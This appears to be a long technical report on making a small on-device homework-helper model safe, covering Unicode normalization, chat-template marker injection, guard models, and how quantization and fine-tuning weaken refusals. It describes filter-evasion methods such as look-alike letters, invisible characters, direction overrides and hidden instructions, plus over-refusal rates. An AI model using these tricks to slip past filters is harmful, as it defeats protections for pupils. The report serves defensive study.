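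Apple's new framework could give a model hub more influence over finished apps. If an app downloads its model from Hugging Face after installation, as Apple allows, the hub can keep new users from getting the model by removing it. It couldn't do this if the integrator had packaged the model inside the app. Downloading the model could also expose users to unexpected changes in its files unless the integrator specifies the exact version.

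### Runtimes

Ollama and llama.cpp don't filter prompts or answers by default. Ollama calculates a checksum for each file it downloads to confirm that the copy matches the one on the server. The checksum would still match if the uploader had removed the model's refusals. Both programs also normally pass on any mistake a converter made in the chat template.

Ollama's library includes guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but the integrator has to download one, call it before or after the main model, and decide what to do with the result. Whoever sets up the server also has to add any password, which matters if they make the server reachable from the internet.

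Runtime maintainers could include a small guard model that is on by default and that integrators can replace. This would follow Lampson's idea of a lower layer that applications can override, and it would help companies that never thought about filtering. Researchers who study harmful text would have to turn it off, which is a small inconvenience. A bigger problem is that app makers can build llama.cpp from source and leave out whatever they don't want, and a guard model that adds 440 megabytes to a phone app would be an obvious thing to leave out.

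## Tests of input normalization

A guard model can add hundreds of megabytes to an app, while input normalization needs only a little code. Choosing which characters to change is difficult, because a rule that fixes one pupil's question can corrupt another's.

### Why matching text can differ to a computer

Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode, the standard that assigns them, often allows more than one way to write the same text. The letter é can be stored as one number, or as two, one for the e and one for the accent. Both look the same on screen, but a filter that compares the numbers won't match a word stored one way with the same word stored the other way.

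The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls these two versions canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same character and should always look alike. Normalization Form C, or NFC, splits such characters into their parts, puts the accents in a fixed order and rejoins them wherever a single code exists. NFC leaves unaccented English unchanged, and when it replaces a character, such as the ohm sign with the Greek letter omega, the result looks the same.

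A stronger form, NFKC, also merges related characters that may look different. It turns the wide letters found in Japanese text into ordinary ones and superscript digits into normal digits. This helps a filter recognize words in unusual lettering, but in a homework app it can change the numbers in a question. A pupil who asks about 10² gets an answer about 102, and 2¼ becomes 21/4. Changing H₂O to H2O does no harm, so a company that tested only chemistry questions might miss the problem. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

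Unicode normalization does not merge letters from different alphabets. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a usually look identical, but they remain separate letters. *Data interference* (2025) calls such pairs homoglyphs and notes that they can disrupt tools for detecting hate speech.

To catch look-alike characters, a program needs a table of them. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with about 6,565 entries, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. If the text may run from right to left, the program first puts it in display order. It then separates accents from their letters, drops characters that are normally invisible, replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alikes, and separates the accents again. The result is called a skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons match.

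A skeleton is useful for comparing strings but unsuitable for reading. The table treats the digit 1 as a lower-case L, so the skeleton of "11 + 1" is "ll + l". Legitimate words in different languages can also share a skeleton, as the Russian word for litter, "сор", does with the English word "cop". The Unicode Consortium warns that a simple search for strings with a look-alike in another alphabet will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

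### Invisible and direction-changing characters

Some Unicode characters have no visible shape. If a zero-width space ends up in the middle of "ammonia", neither NFC nor NFKC removes it. Deleting every invisible character would remove it, but would also damage text in languages that need such characters. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), only an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner distinguishes "a letter" from "names" in Persian. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without a non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a related character, the zero-width joiner, to look right. Many emoji use the joiner too. The woman scientist emoji is a woman and a microscope linked by a joiner, and without it the pupil sees two separate pictures.

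A better rule allows these characters only where they have a purpose. The Unicode Consortium describes suitable contexts, such as a non-joiner between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect. A non-joiner inside "ammonia" fails that test, so the app can delete it. The Unicode rules are for identifiers such as usernames, so an app that applied them to whole messages would need an exception for emoji.

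*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether models follow instructions hidden in invisible characters. Models without tools complied in at most 17% of cases, but compliance was much higher when models had tools that let them decode the text. The homework helper has no such tools, which lowers its risk. *Reverse CAPTCHA* recommends removing the specific patterns used for hiding text, including a block called tag characters. This narrower rule would still turn the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, because they contain tag characters.

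Other invisible characters control the direction of text. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but numbers and English words inside them run from left to right. The computer stores the characters in reading order and rearranges them for display. One kind of control, the override, forces characters to appear in a particular direction, so the user can see something different from the stored text that the filter and the model read. The Unicode Consortium (2026), which specifies the rules for rearranging text, advises avoiding overrides wherever possible for security reasons.

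Other direction controls help an Arabic speaker write a sentence that contains an English formula, and an app should normally keep them. Several kinds come in pairs, where one character starts an effect and another ends it. Deleting only the second can disturb the display of much of the text, so an app should remove an override together with the character that ends it.

### The order of the steps

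Above all, the filter, the model and the user's screen should use the same text. If the filter checks a cleaned copy but the app sends the original to the model, the model receives text that the filter didn't check. If the model gets the cleaned text but the screen shows the original, a pupil who typed 10² can't see why the answer is about 102.

A suitable order for the homework helper would be:

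1. **Check that the input is valid text and limit its length.** This comes first because even reading the text can cause a fault. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* describes a bug in llama.cpp's tokenizer, the part that divides text into tokens, which let specially written input overflow the program's memory. Version b5721 fixed it, but an app that bundles an older version still has the bug. The app needs the update as well as the length limit.
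2. **Keep the raw text for comparison.** *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking the raw and normalized versions against each other and recording what changed. The homework helper could do this in memory and ask the pupil to retype a message with a suspicious number of invisible characters, without storing the conversation.
3. **Remove unwanted invisible characters and direction overrides**, using rules that suit the app's languages.
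4. **Apply NFC.** Deleting a character brings its neighbours together, so a letter and an accent may now need joining. The Unicode Consortium notes that two normalized strings can form an unnormalized one when a program joins them. The app should therefore also apply NFC after it combines pieces of text.
5. **Show the cleaned message on the screen**, so that the pupil can see what the model will read.
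6. **Run the input filter on the same text.** The filter can also check a temporary copy made with NFKC and the look-alike table. The app then discards this copy and never gives it to the model or the pupil.
7. **Put the message into the chat template as ordinary text.** Any search for imitation turn markers belongs here, because cleaning can complete a marker that was broken up in the original.
8. **Tokenize the text and run the model**, without letting another component change the message. The reply needs the same cleaning before the output filter checks it and the pupil sees it.

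Normalization steps can easily interfere with legitimate text and with each other. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing personal AI assistants, cleans untrusted text in five steps. It replaces control characters, removes direction controls, removes zero-width characters, marks lines that imitate speaker labels, and inserts a zero-width character before lines that could close a quoted block of code. The third step deletes the joiners that Persian and emoji need. The fifth adds the kind of character that the third removes, so a runtime that removed zero-width characters again would undo the protection.

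### Keeping user text apart from the model's markers

The markers in a chat template are special tokens, which have their own numbers in the tokenizer's vocabulary. If an app joins the system prompt, the user's message and the markers into one string before tokenizing, the tokenizer may turn any marker spelled out in the message into the real token. The model may then treat the user's words as system instructions. It is safer to tokenize the message separately, with recognition of special tokens switched off, and insert the real markers by number.

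An integrator has to check that the switch covers every marker. *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)*, a readable conversion of Google's file, explains that the tokenizer never matches "control" entries from typed text but matches "user-defined" entries exactly as written. Only three of Gemma 3's 262,144 entries are control entries, and they mark padding and the beginning and end of a text. The markers for speakers' turns are not control entries.

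A list of forbidden markers also goes out of date. Gemma 4 reassigns 6,206 marker numbers, so a company that upgraded from Gemma 3 and kept its old list could miss some markers.

### What the published tokenizers already do

A developer can include a normalizer in the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documents several, including NFC and one that converts text to lower case. *TokSuite* (2025) explains that without a Unicode normalizer, the tokenizer processes characters exactly as they arrive, and its vocabulary may contain two tokens that both look like é.

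Llama 3's tokenizer, which Llama 3.2 also uses, has no NFC step, according to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Gemma's normalizer only replaces spaces with a visible marker, which helps the tokenizer find word boundaries. Qwen's tokenizer file specifies NFC. None of these settings removes zero-width spaces or merges Cyrillic and Latin letters.

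An integrator that chooses gpt-oss or Phi should look for the normalizer entry in the tokenizer file itself. OpenAI's file, *gpt-oss-20b / tokenizer.json*, is public, but at 27.9 megabytes it is too big for Hugging Face to display, so the integrator has to download it.

The runtime may also ignore the developer's setting. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, which companies mostly use on servers, apply the NFC setting. Llama.cpp and Ollama don't read that part of the file and have no NFC function. If the homework company tests Qwen on a server with vLLM and then ships it in a phone app with llama.cpp, the same question can reach the model as different text. This will make no difference for most English questions, but it matters more for languages with many accents, especially when pupils paste text from elsewhere.

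Even a runtime that applies NFC usually applies it inside the tokenizer, after a separate input filter has checked the message. If a company runs Qwen on a server with Llama Guard as its filter, the two models may process different versions of the same message, because Qwen's tokenizer normalizes the text and Llama Guard's doesn't. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing that the filter and the main model handle unusual characters in the same way. Normalizing the text once, before passing it to either model, avoids most of the problem.

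### Experiments with and without normalization

The experiment closest to the homework helper's situation used a small Polish safety filter. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a model with 124 million parameters to recognize hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 test prompts in six ways and ran the filter with and without a cleaning step that reversed most of the changes.

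The alterations changed an average of 8.7% of the filter's decisions without cleaning and 3.0% with it. The share fell from 5.5% to zero for look-alike letters and from 14.6% to 3.0% for repeated letters. Cleaning also raised the filter's average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful text it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, from 0.405 to 0.473. The score on the unaltered prompts was 0.496, so cleaning recovered about three-quarters of the loss.

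Some of this cleaning would be unsafe outside a filter. For example, it turns digits that stand in for letters back into letters, which would ruin an arithmetic question if the cleaned text reached the model. Górski and colleagues left missing Polish accents alone because the filter already handled them. They acknowledge that they tested the cleaner against alterations they had made themselves. An attacker who knew about the cleaner could try something else, and a heavy combination of alterations still changed 7.8% of decisions.

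*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) shows how much input normalization depends on anticipating the alterations. A small open model that chooses between named options lost 34.9% of its previously correct answers when the input contained unusual Unicode characters. A normalizer written for those kinds of alteration reduced the loss to 1.5%. Another, designed from a narrower set of examples and finalized before the test, reduced it only to 23.7%. A real integrator is probably closer to the second case, because it can't know in advance what every user will paste into the app.

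Neither cleaner lowered the model's overall accuracy on unaltered text. This is encouraging for filters, but it doesn't show that the cleaned text was fit for people to read, since a model may still label a Persian sentence correctly after the cleaner has damaged its spelling.

NFKC alone does little against look-alike letters because it was never meant to merge alphabets. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text and found that altered text evaded it 41% of the time, with or without NFKC. The researchers therefore added a table that replaces look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic с, with Latin letters before the detector reads the text. At its normal setting, the detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-generated, but that weakness doesn't explain why NFKC made no difference.

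Someone who trains a filter also has to decide when to clean the text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of AI-generated writing, found that cleaning helped when the detector was in use, but cleaning the training data as well removed altered examples the model could learn from. Its method strips accents and every invisible formatting character. That may be acceptable for a detector that only returns a label, but a chat model needs the accents because it has to answer the text.

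For an integrator, a system-prompt warning about altered text is a weak substitute for normalizing the input. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) measured how often language models kept their correct moderation decisions on Chinese text after some characters were split into parts or replaced with similar ones from other scripts. A warning in the prompt raised this rate from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for replacements.

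Normalization can also change decisions about ordinary messages. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) ran an OpenAI moderation model on 18,373 informal sentences in English, Korean and Vietnamese, and then on versions with standard spelling. Standardizing spelling alters text much more than NFC does. The decision changed for 385 sentences, or 2.1%, and the share flagged rose from 7.0% to 7.6%, so roughly 250 sentences must have gained a flag and 135 lost one. The experiment doesn't show which decisions were right, but an integrator that corrects spelling before filtering should expect some messages to gain flags and others to lose them.

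### Who can normalize text safely

A runtime is well placed to apply NFC because the risk to ordinary writing is small. Llama.cpp and Ollama could start by following the setting in Qwen's file. An operating system could offer the same function and fix any faults in it centrally, as Apple did with the filter failures reported in April 2026.

Runtime maintainers could also supply tested rules for invisible characters in Persian, emoji and other common cases, but the integrator has to choose the rules that suit its users. The developer of a guard model is the natural choice to supply the look-alike table, as long as the model applies it only to its own temporary copy of the text.

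| Step | Party that can do it safely | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Check the input and limit its length | The runtime | The integrator sets a limit long enough for a pasted essay |
| Apply NFC | The runtime or operating system | It runs before the filter as well as before the model |
| Remove invisible characters | The integrator, with shared rules | It tests the languages and emoji that its users need |
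| Remove direction overrides | The operating system or integrator | It removes both halves of a pair and keeps useful controls |
| Apply NFKC and the look-alike table | Whoever builds the filter | The changed copy never reaches the model or the screen |
| Keep user text apart from special tokens | The runtime | The developer identifies every marker, and the integrator tokenizes messages separately |
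| Show the text that the model reads | The integrator | It updates the screen after cleaning the message |

This work is manageable for the homework company, which can use existing code for most of the steps and then test the finished app with a Persian word, a joined emoji, an accented name and 10². If any of them looks different on the screen or reaches the model in another form, the cleaning changes too much.

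## Tests of refusal and filtering in small models

Clean text helps only if the model and the filter then block harmful prompts and allow harmless ones. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, tested Qwen3-4B, a model slightly larger than the one in the homework helper. They gave it 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with and without checks on the input and output. Adding the checks raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 69% to 88%, but also raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 1.5% to 10.5%.

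But a filter doesn't always help. When Zhou and colleagues put the same model behind NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit for adding such checks, the combination blocked only 52% of the harmful prompts.

### How developers train refusal

After the first stage of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for dangerous instructions. To teach it to refuse, the developer pairs harmful requests with good replies and adjusts the weights to make each reply more probable after its request. Many developers then add preference training, in which people or another model compare two replies and the developer trains the model to favour the better one. The examples also need to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, or the model may learn to refuse anything with an alarming word in it.

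*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training models on replies that state a refusal with training them on replies that only explain why the request is harmful. At sizes from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, models trained on explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. An integrator can't tell from a downloaded model file which kind of reply the developer used.

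Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are partly separate steps inside a model. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that researchers can read the two steps from the model's internal state at different tokens. They can read whether a request is harmful at the request's last token, and whether the model will refuse it at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins.

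### From a score to a decision

A guard model such as Llama Guard 4 labels a prompt or reply "safe" or "unsafe", according to NVIDIA's page for the model. If the label is "unsafe", the model also lists the categories the text violates, such as S9 for indiscriminate weapons or S11 for suicide and self-harm.

Like any language model, it calculates a probability for each possible next token before it writes one. An integrator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and block everything above a chosen threshold. If the pupil's question about bleach and ammonia scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through and a threshold of 0.3 blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

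Two rates describe this trade-off. Recall is the share of harmful items the guard flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an integrator can treat as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). In *AprielGuard* (2025), researchers at the software company ServiceNow tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 11 public datasets. Switching from the loose to the strict setting raised recall from 87% to 94%, cutting the harmful items missed by about half, but doubled the false-positive rate from 9% to 18%.

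In some internal tests, Meta found that filtering inputs prevented more violations than filtering outputs, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. An output filter gives the model a chance to answer a risky question safely, so the pupil could still get a warning about toxic gas.

The app also has to act on the filter's decision. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of their system that recorded rejections at the input but still processed the requests. The share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, although the input check was just as accurate. An integrator could cause the same failure by logging a guard's verdict but forgetting to stop the model.

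### Smaller and larger models

A model's family seems to matter more than its size. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found that their behaviour varied more between families than between sizes or generations of one family. On a benchmark called OR-Bench, three models of almost the same size behaved very differently:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
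|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely (*r* = −0.03), so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe. Airavata, an Indian model with 7 billion parameters, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still answered 11.7% of harmful ones unsafely.

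*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that parameter count had no effect on how often models refused politically sensitive prompts, and attributes differences in refusal rates to the developers' safety training. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters complied with 3.1%, 1.4% and 2.1% of harmful requests, while Ministral-8B complied with 24.3%.

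Most of these models have at least 7 billion parameters, which is more than most phones can comfortably run. There is less evidence about smaller models, and it is less reassuring. In *LiteLMGuard* (2025), Nakka, Dani and colleagues ran seven small models on phones and found that Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of direct harmful requests. Their scoring method looks for typical refusal phrases, so it may count a confused answer as an unsafe one. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) also found that the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 was clearly less safe than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Size probably matters among the smallest models, but an integrator would learn more from testing a particular model than from its parameter count.

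Results can also depend heavily on the choice of test prompts. The unprotected Qwen3-4B model let through 31% of the harmful prompts in the experiment that opened this section, but only 15.75% of those in HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests.

### Quantized copies

Most phone apps need a quantized model, and ordinary quality checks can miss a serious drop in how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of these, answer quality stayed about the same or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst cases were 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 1B in two common formats, AWQ and GPTQ. The 3-billion-parameter version, which the homework company might use, refused 23 points less often in AWQ and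 21 points less often in GPTQ.

Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for llama.cpp, did much better. Using a judge model, Kadadekar found that refusal changed by less than 3 points in all six models. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies after the full set of tests, and advises against assuming the format is safe for every model.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three models with their 16-bit originals. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy's refusal rate on harmless requests written in a similar style was also 5.7 percentage points higher, so the change isn't a clear improvement. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction, with harmful replies rising from 18.0% to 24.2% in a stress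 test that makes refusal harder. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The 4-bit model's weights are *W* + *E*, where *W* is the original weights and *E* is the rounding error. Kaya built versions with weights *W* + *aE* for several values of *a*, and others that replaced *E* with random noise or a shuffled copy of the error. The random versions changed refusal by close to zero on average. With the real error, the change grew roughly in proportion to *a*, and at *a* = −1 the estimated change was in the opposite direction. Adding half of Llama's rounding error lowered its compliance by 5.8 points, while a standard measure of text quality barely changed.

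The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between conversion tools. Kadadekar found a large loss of refusals in Llama-3.2-3B in AWQ format, while Kaya found no significant change. They tested different files, so rounding may help explain the disagreement, but they also used different prompts. The homework company can't rely on somebody else's test of "the 4-bit version" unless it used the same file.

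Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit copy changed significantly. At 8 bits, a 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 3 gigabytes, twice the size of the 4-bit copy, and is too large for many phone apps.

*Broken on Arrival* (2026) describes quantized models in public registries that don't work properly at all, and cites earlier tests in which very low-bit copies of Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-3B were unusable. An integrator would probably notice such a failure within minutes. The copies that Kadadekar describes are more dangerous because their ordinary answers still look good.

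### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals more than quantization does, even when all the training examples are harmless. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used only 1,600 examples and LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

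| Model | Harmful compliance before fine-tuning | In LoRA versions with weakened refusal | In the other LoRA versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

The type of data made a large difference. General collections of instructions and answers weakened refusal in 54 of the 63 LoRA versions of the seven main models. Mathematics word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal unchanged, although the mathematics problems weakened it in OLMo-2-13B.

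To find out what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal states. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in all 138 versions. Just before the answer, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. The models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this distinction had less influence on how the models began to answer.

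The homework company's school exercises resemble the mathematics data, but the results for that data conflict. In the other study, Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after training on GSM8K, the same collection of mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The training settings may explain the difference, but a small company has no easy way to know which result its own settings will produce.

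Chance also affects test results. Cao and colleagues repeated each run three times with different random seeds, and harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points between runs with the same model and data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that Llama-based models gave more harmful answers at a higher temperature, which makes replies more varied. The homework company therefore needs to test the exact file it will ship, at the settings the app will use, even if a model from an earlier training run did well.

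In the same study, safety fell much less when researchers fine-tuned a model on answers it had written itself than when they used answers from elsewhere. This suggests that most of the damage comes from the new content rather than from training itself. Fine-tuning on a model's own answers could reduce the damage, but it may not help a company that wants to teach the model something new.

### Small guard models

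A filter can compensate for weakened refusals if it works well and fits on the device. Guard models, like chat models, don't reliably improve with size. In *AprielGuard*'s tests of harmful content, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 caught 67% of harmful text and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless text. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1, with only 2 billion parameters, caught 86% but wrongly flagged 17%.

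Llama Prompt Guard 2 looks only for attempts to manipulate a model, so it cannot replace such a guard. In the same tests, its 86-million-parameter version caught 77% of those attempts but only 2% of harmful content.

LiteLMGuard is one of the smallest filters that check for harmful requests. It has about 15 million parameters and takes around 135 milliseconds on a phone. On its makers' dataset, it missed 1.6% of the requests it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 2.9% of the others. It reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average on two other datasets, but these contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure false alarms. LiteLMGuard also checks only the request, so it can't catch an unsafe answer to a harmless one.

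Several guards of intermediate size check both questions and replies. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters that beat Llama Guard 4 on average F1 score. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports an average score of 84.8 for its own 0.6-billion-parameter guard, compared with 80.1 or 81.3, depending on the setting, for the Qwen3Guard of the same size. In both cases the guard's developers ran the comparison themselves, so integrators should treat the rankings with caution.

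False alarm rates are harder to compare because they depend on which harmless examples are used. The chip maker's paper *Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of one set of harmless items, while the chip maker's own guard flagged 9.8%.

When checking replies, small guard models can also mistake the language of refusal for evidence that a reply is safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found this problem to be 6 to 7 percentage points worse in the smaller version than in the larger one in three families of guard models.

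### Languages other than English

Many guard models perform worse outside English. In Meta's own test of replies, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69% of harmful replies in English but only 43% on average in seven other languages. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless replies in those languages, 3% compared with 11% in English.

Other guards flag harmless messages. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports a test of several guards on real messages from Polish users. Only 7.82% of the messages that Llama Guard 3 1B flagged were harmful by its own definitions. Some multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of Polish prompts. The researchers labelled only messages that at least one guard had flagged, so they couldn't measure how much harmful text all the guards missed.

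*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that check the actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software. The kind of error the guards made in other languages depended partly on their size. Guards with 12 billion parameters or more tended to block more harmless actions, while small guards, the ones a phone app could use, missed more attacks.

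*AprielGuard* reports more optimistic results, with its own guard scoring similarly in most of the eight languages and regional variants tested, apart from a slight drop in Japanese. But the tests were machine-translated from English. Translated tests are unlikely to resemble a Polish twelve-year-old's slang, so the results from real Polish messages are probably a better guide for the homework company.

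### Memory and time on a phone

A 12-billion-parameter guard such as Llama Guard 4 needs about 6 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, four times as much as the 1.5-gigabyte model it protects. Running both at once would take about 7.5 gigabytes, before counting working memory, the operating system and other apps.

| Guard | Parameters | Approximate weights at 4 bits | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
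| LiteLMGuard | 15 million | 8 MB | Questions |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 22 million | 11 MB | Attempts to manipulate the model |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 150 MB | Questions and replies |
| Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, smallest versions | 0.6 billion | 300 MB | Questions and replies |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's compressed version | About 1 billion | 440 MB | Questions and replies |
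| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 billion | 1 GB | Questions and replies |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 6 GB | Questions, replies and images |

Except for Meta's compressed guard, these sizes come from simple calculations, and the smallest guards often run with more bits per weight. A guard with 0.6 billion parameters would add about a fifth to the size of the homework helper's model, which seems acceptable. But most published scores are for the original guard, not a 4-bit copy. If quantization can change what a chat model refuses, it may also change what a guard flags, so the integrator has to test the compressed guard.

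A guard model's speed can be a bigger obstacle than its memory use. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter guard to check an agent that operates apps on a phone. It stopped 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same model before this training, and premature blocking fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. These gains are large for a small model and suggest that training a guard for one task is worthwhile. At 4 bits, however, the guard typically took 4.7 seconds to check one action on a high-end phone chip. Few pupils would wait that long both before and after every answer, though a guard for short text questions should be much faster because it wouldn't have to read screenshots or keep track of a long task.

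### What two error rates mean together

Suppose the homework helper's model fails to refuse 20% of harmful requests and its filter misses 10% of all harmful requests. If the two failures are independent, pupils get harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests (0.20 × 0.10). If the filter misses only requests that the model also fails to refuse, they get harmful answers to 10%.

In the second case, the filter still catches 90% of all harmful requests, but only 50% of those that the model would answer. The 50% figure matters more to the integrator, but guard developers don't normally publish it because it depends on the model. The model and the filter are likely to fail on the same requests when they share a weakness, such as poor Polish. But they can also complement each other very well. On HarmBench, 63 of 400 harmful requests succeeded against Qwen3-4B alone, and only one succeeded against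 the full SAFESHIELD system.

When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false alarm rate can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose pupils send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so only 4.3% of blocked requests, or about one in 23, are harmful. The figure for Llama Guard 3 1B on real Polish messages was similarly low, at 7.82%.

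A stricter setting can make this much worse. If the two settings of Qwen3Guard 8B performed on the pupils' requests as they did in *AprielGuard*'s tests, switching from loose to strict would block 7 more harmful requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones. The real increase in blocked harmless requests would probably be smaller, because some of those tests include harmless prompts written to resemble dangerous ones. But a company that looked only at recall might choose the strict setting without realizing how often it would block pupils' homework questions.

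### Testing the finished app

The published experiments can help an integrator rule out a bad model or guard, but they don't measure the failure rate of a particular app. They use standard prompts, often in English and one message at a time, and none covers the homework helper's own system prompt, age group and content policy. Researchers also don't know how often the helper's pupils will ask harmful questions, and that rate largely determines what share of blocked requests are mistakes.

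Even the scoring is uncertain, because most researchers use another language model to judge the replies. After labelling a sample by hand, Kaya estimated that 38.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies in the stress test were harmful, while the judge model had flagged 21.1%. Many of the disagreements were over replies that had reached a length limit. An integrator that uses a judge model should therefore read some of the replies itself.

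Whoever alters the weights is well placed to run the first test, because they usually have both the original and the new file. Kaya's method is to send the same prompts to both and compare the overall rates. Individual answers are a poor guide because the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts in the stress test even for 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not change significantly. Anyone who publishes a quantized model could post the result beside the file. The original developer can make testing easier by publishing its refusal prompts, settings and scores, but it can't test copies it doesn't know about.

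A converter's test covers only the weights. The integrator is normally the only party that has the final model, system prompt, filter and threshold together, so it has to test the whole app and retest it when any of them changes. If the homework company lacks the skill to do this, it can pay a specialist, but it has to give the specialist the finished app and its content policy.

The integrator also decides whether to use the filter at all. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that releasing filters with open weights can be useful, but anyone with access to the model can easily disable them. A pupil using the homework helper usually can't disable its filter, but the company can.

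## Surveys of shipped apps and running servers

An integrator that knows about filters can still ship an app without one. To find out what integrators do, researchers have examined public code, Android apps and servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Most of this software differs from the homework helper in important ways, and nobody seems to have counted the phone apps that include a small open-weight model.

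### Licence terms in public code

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada audited what happens to licences when people build models into software. They collected licence data for 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for Python files that named any of 9,112 popular models. They kept the roughly 136,000 projects whose code loaded the model, identified the licences in each project with a scanner, and compared them with the model's licence.

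Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% broke the researchers' compatibility rules. In 84.9% of those cases, the model had a machine-learning licence (one with use restrictions) and the project had a permissive licence.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from training dataset to model to application. In chains where all three had a recognizable licence, machine-learning licences were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application.

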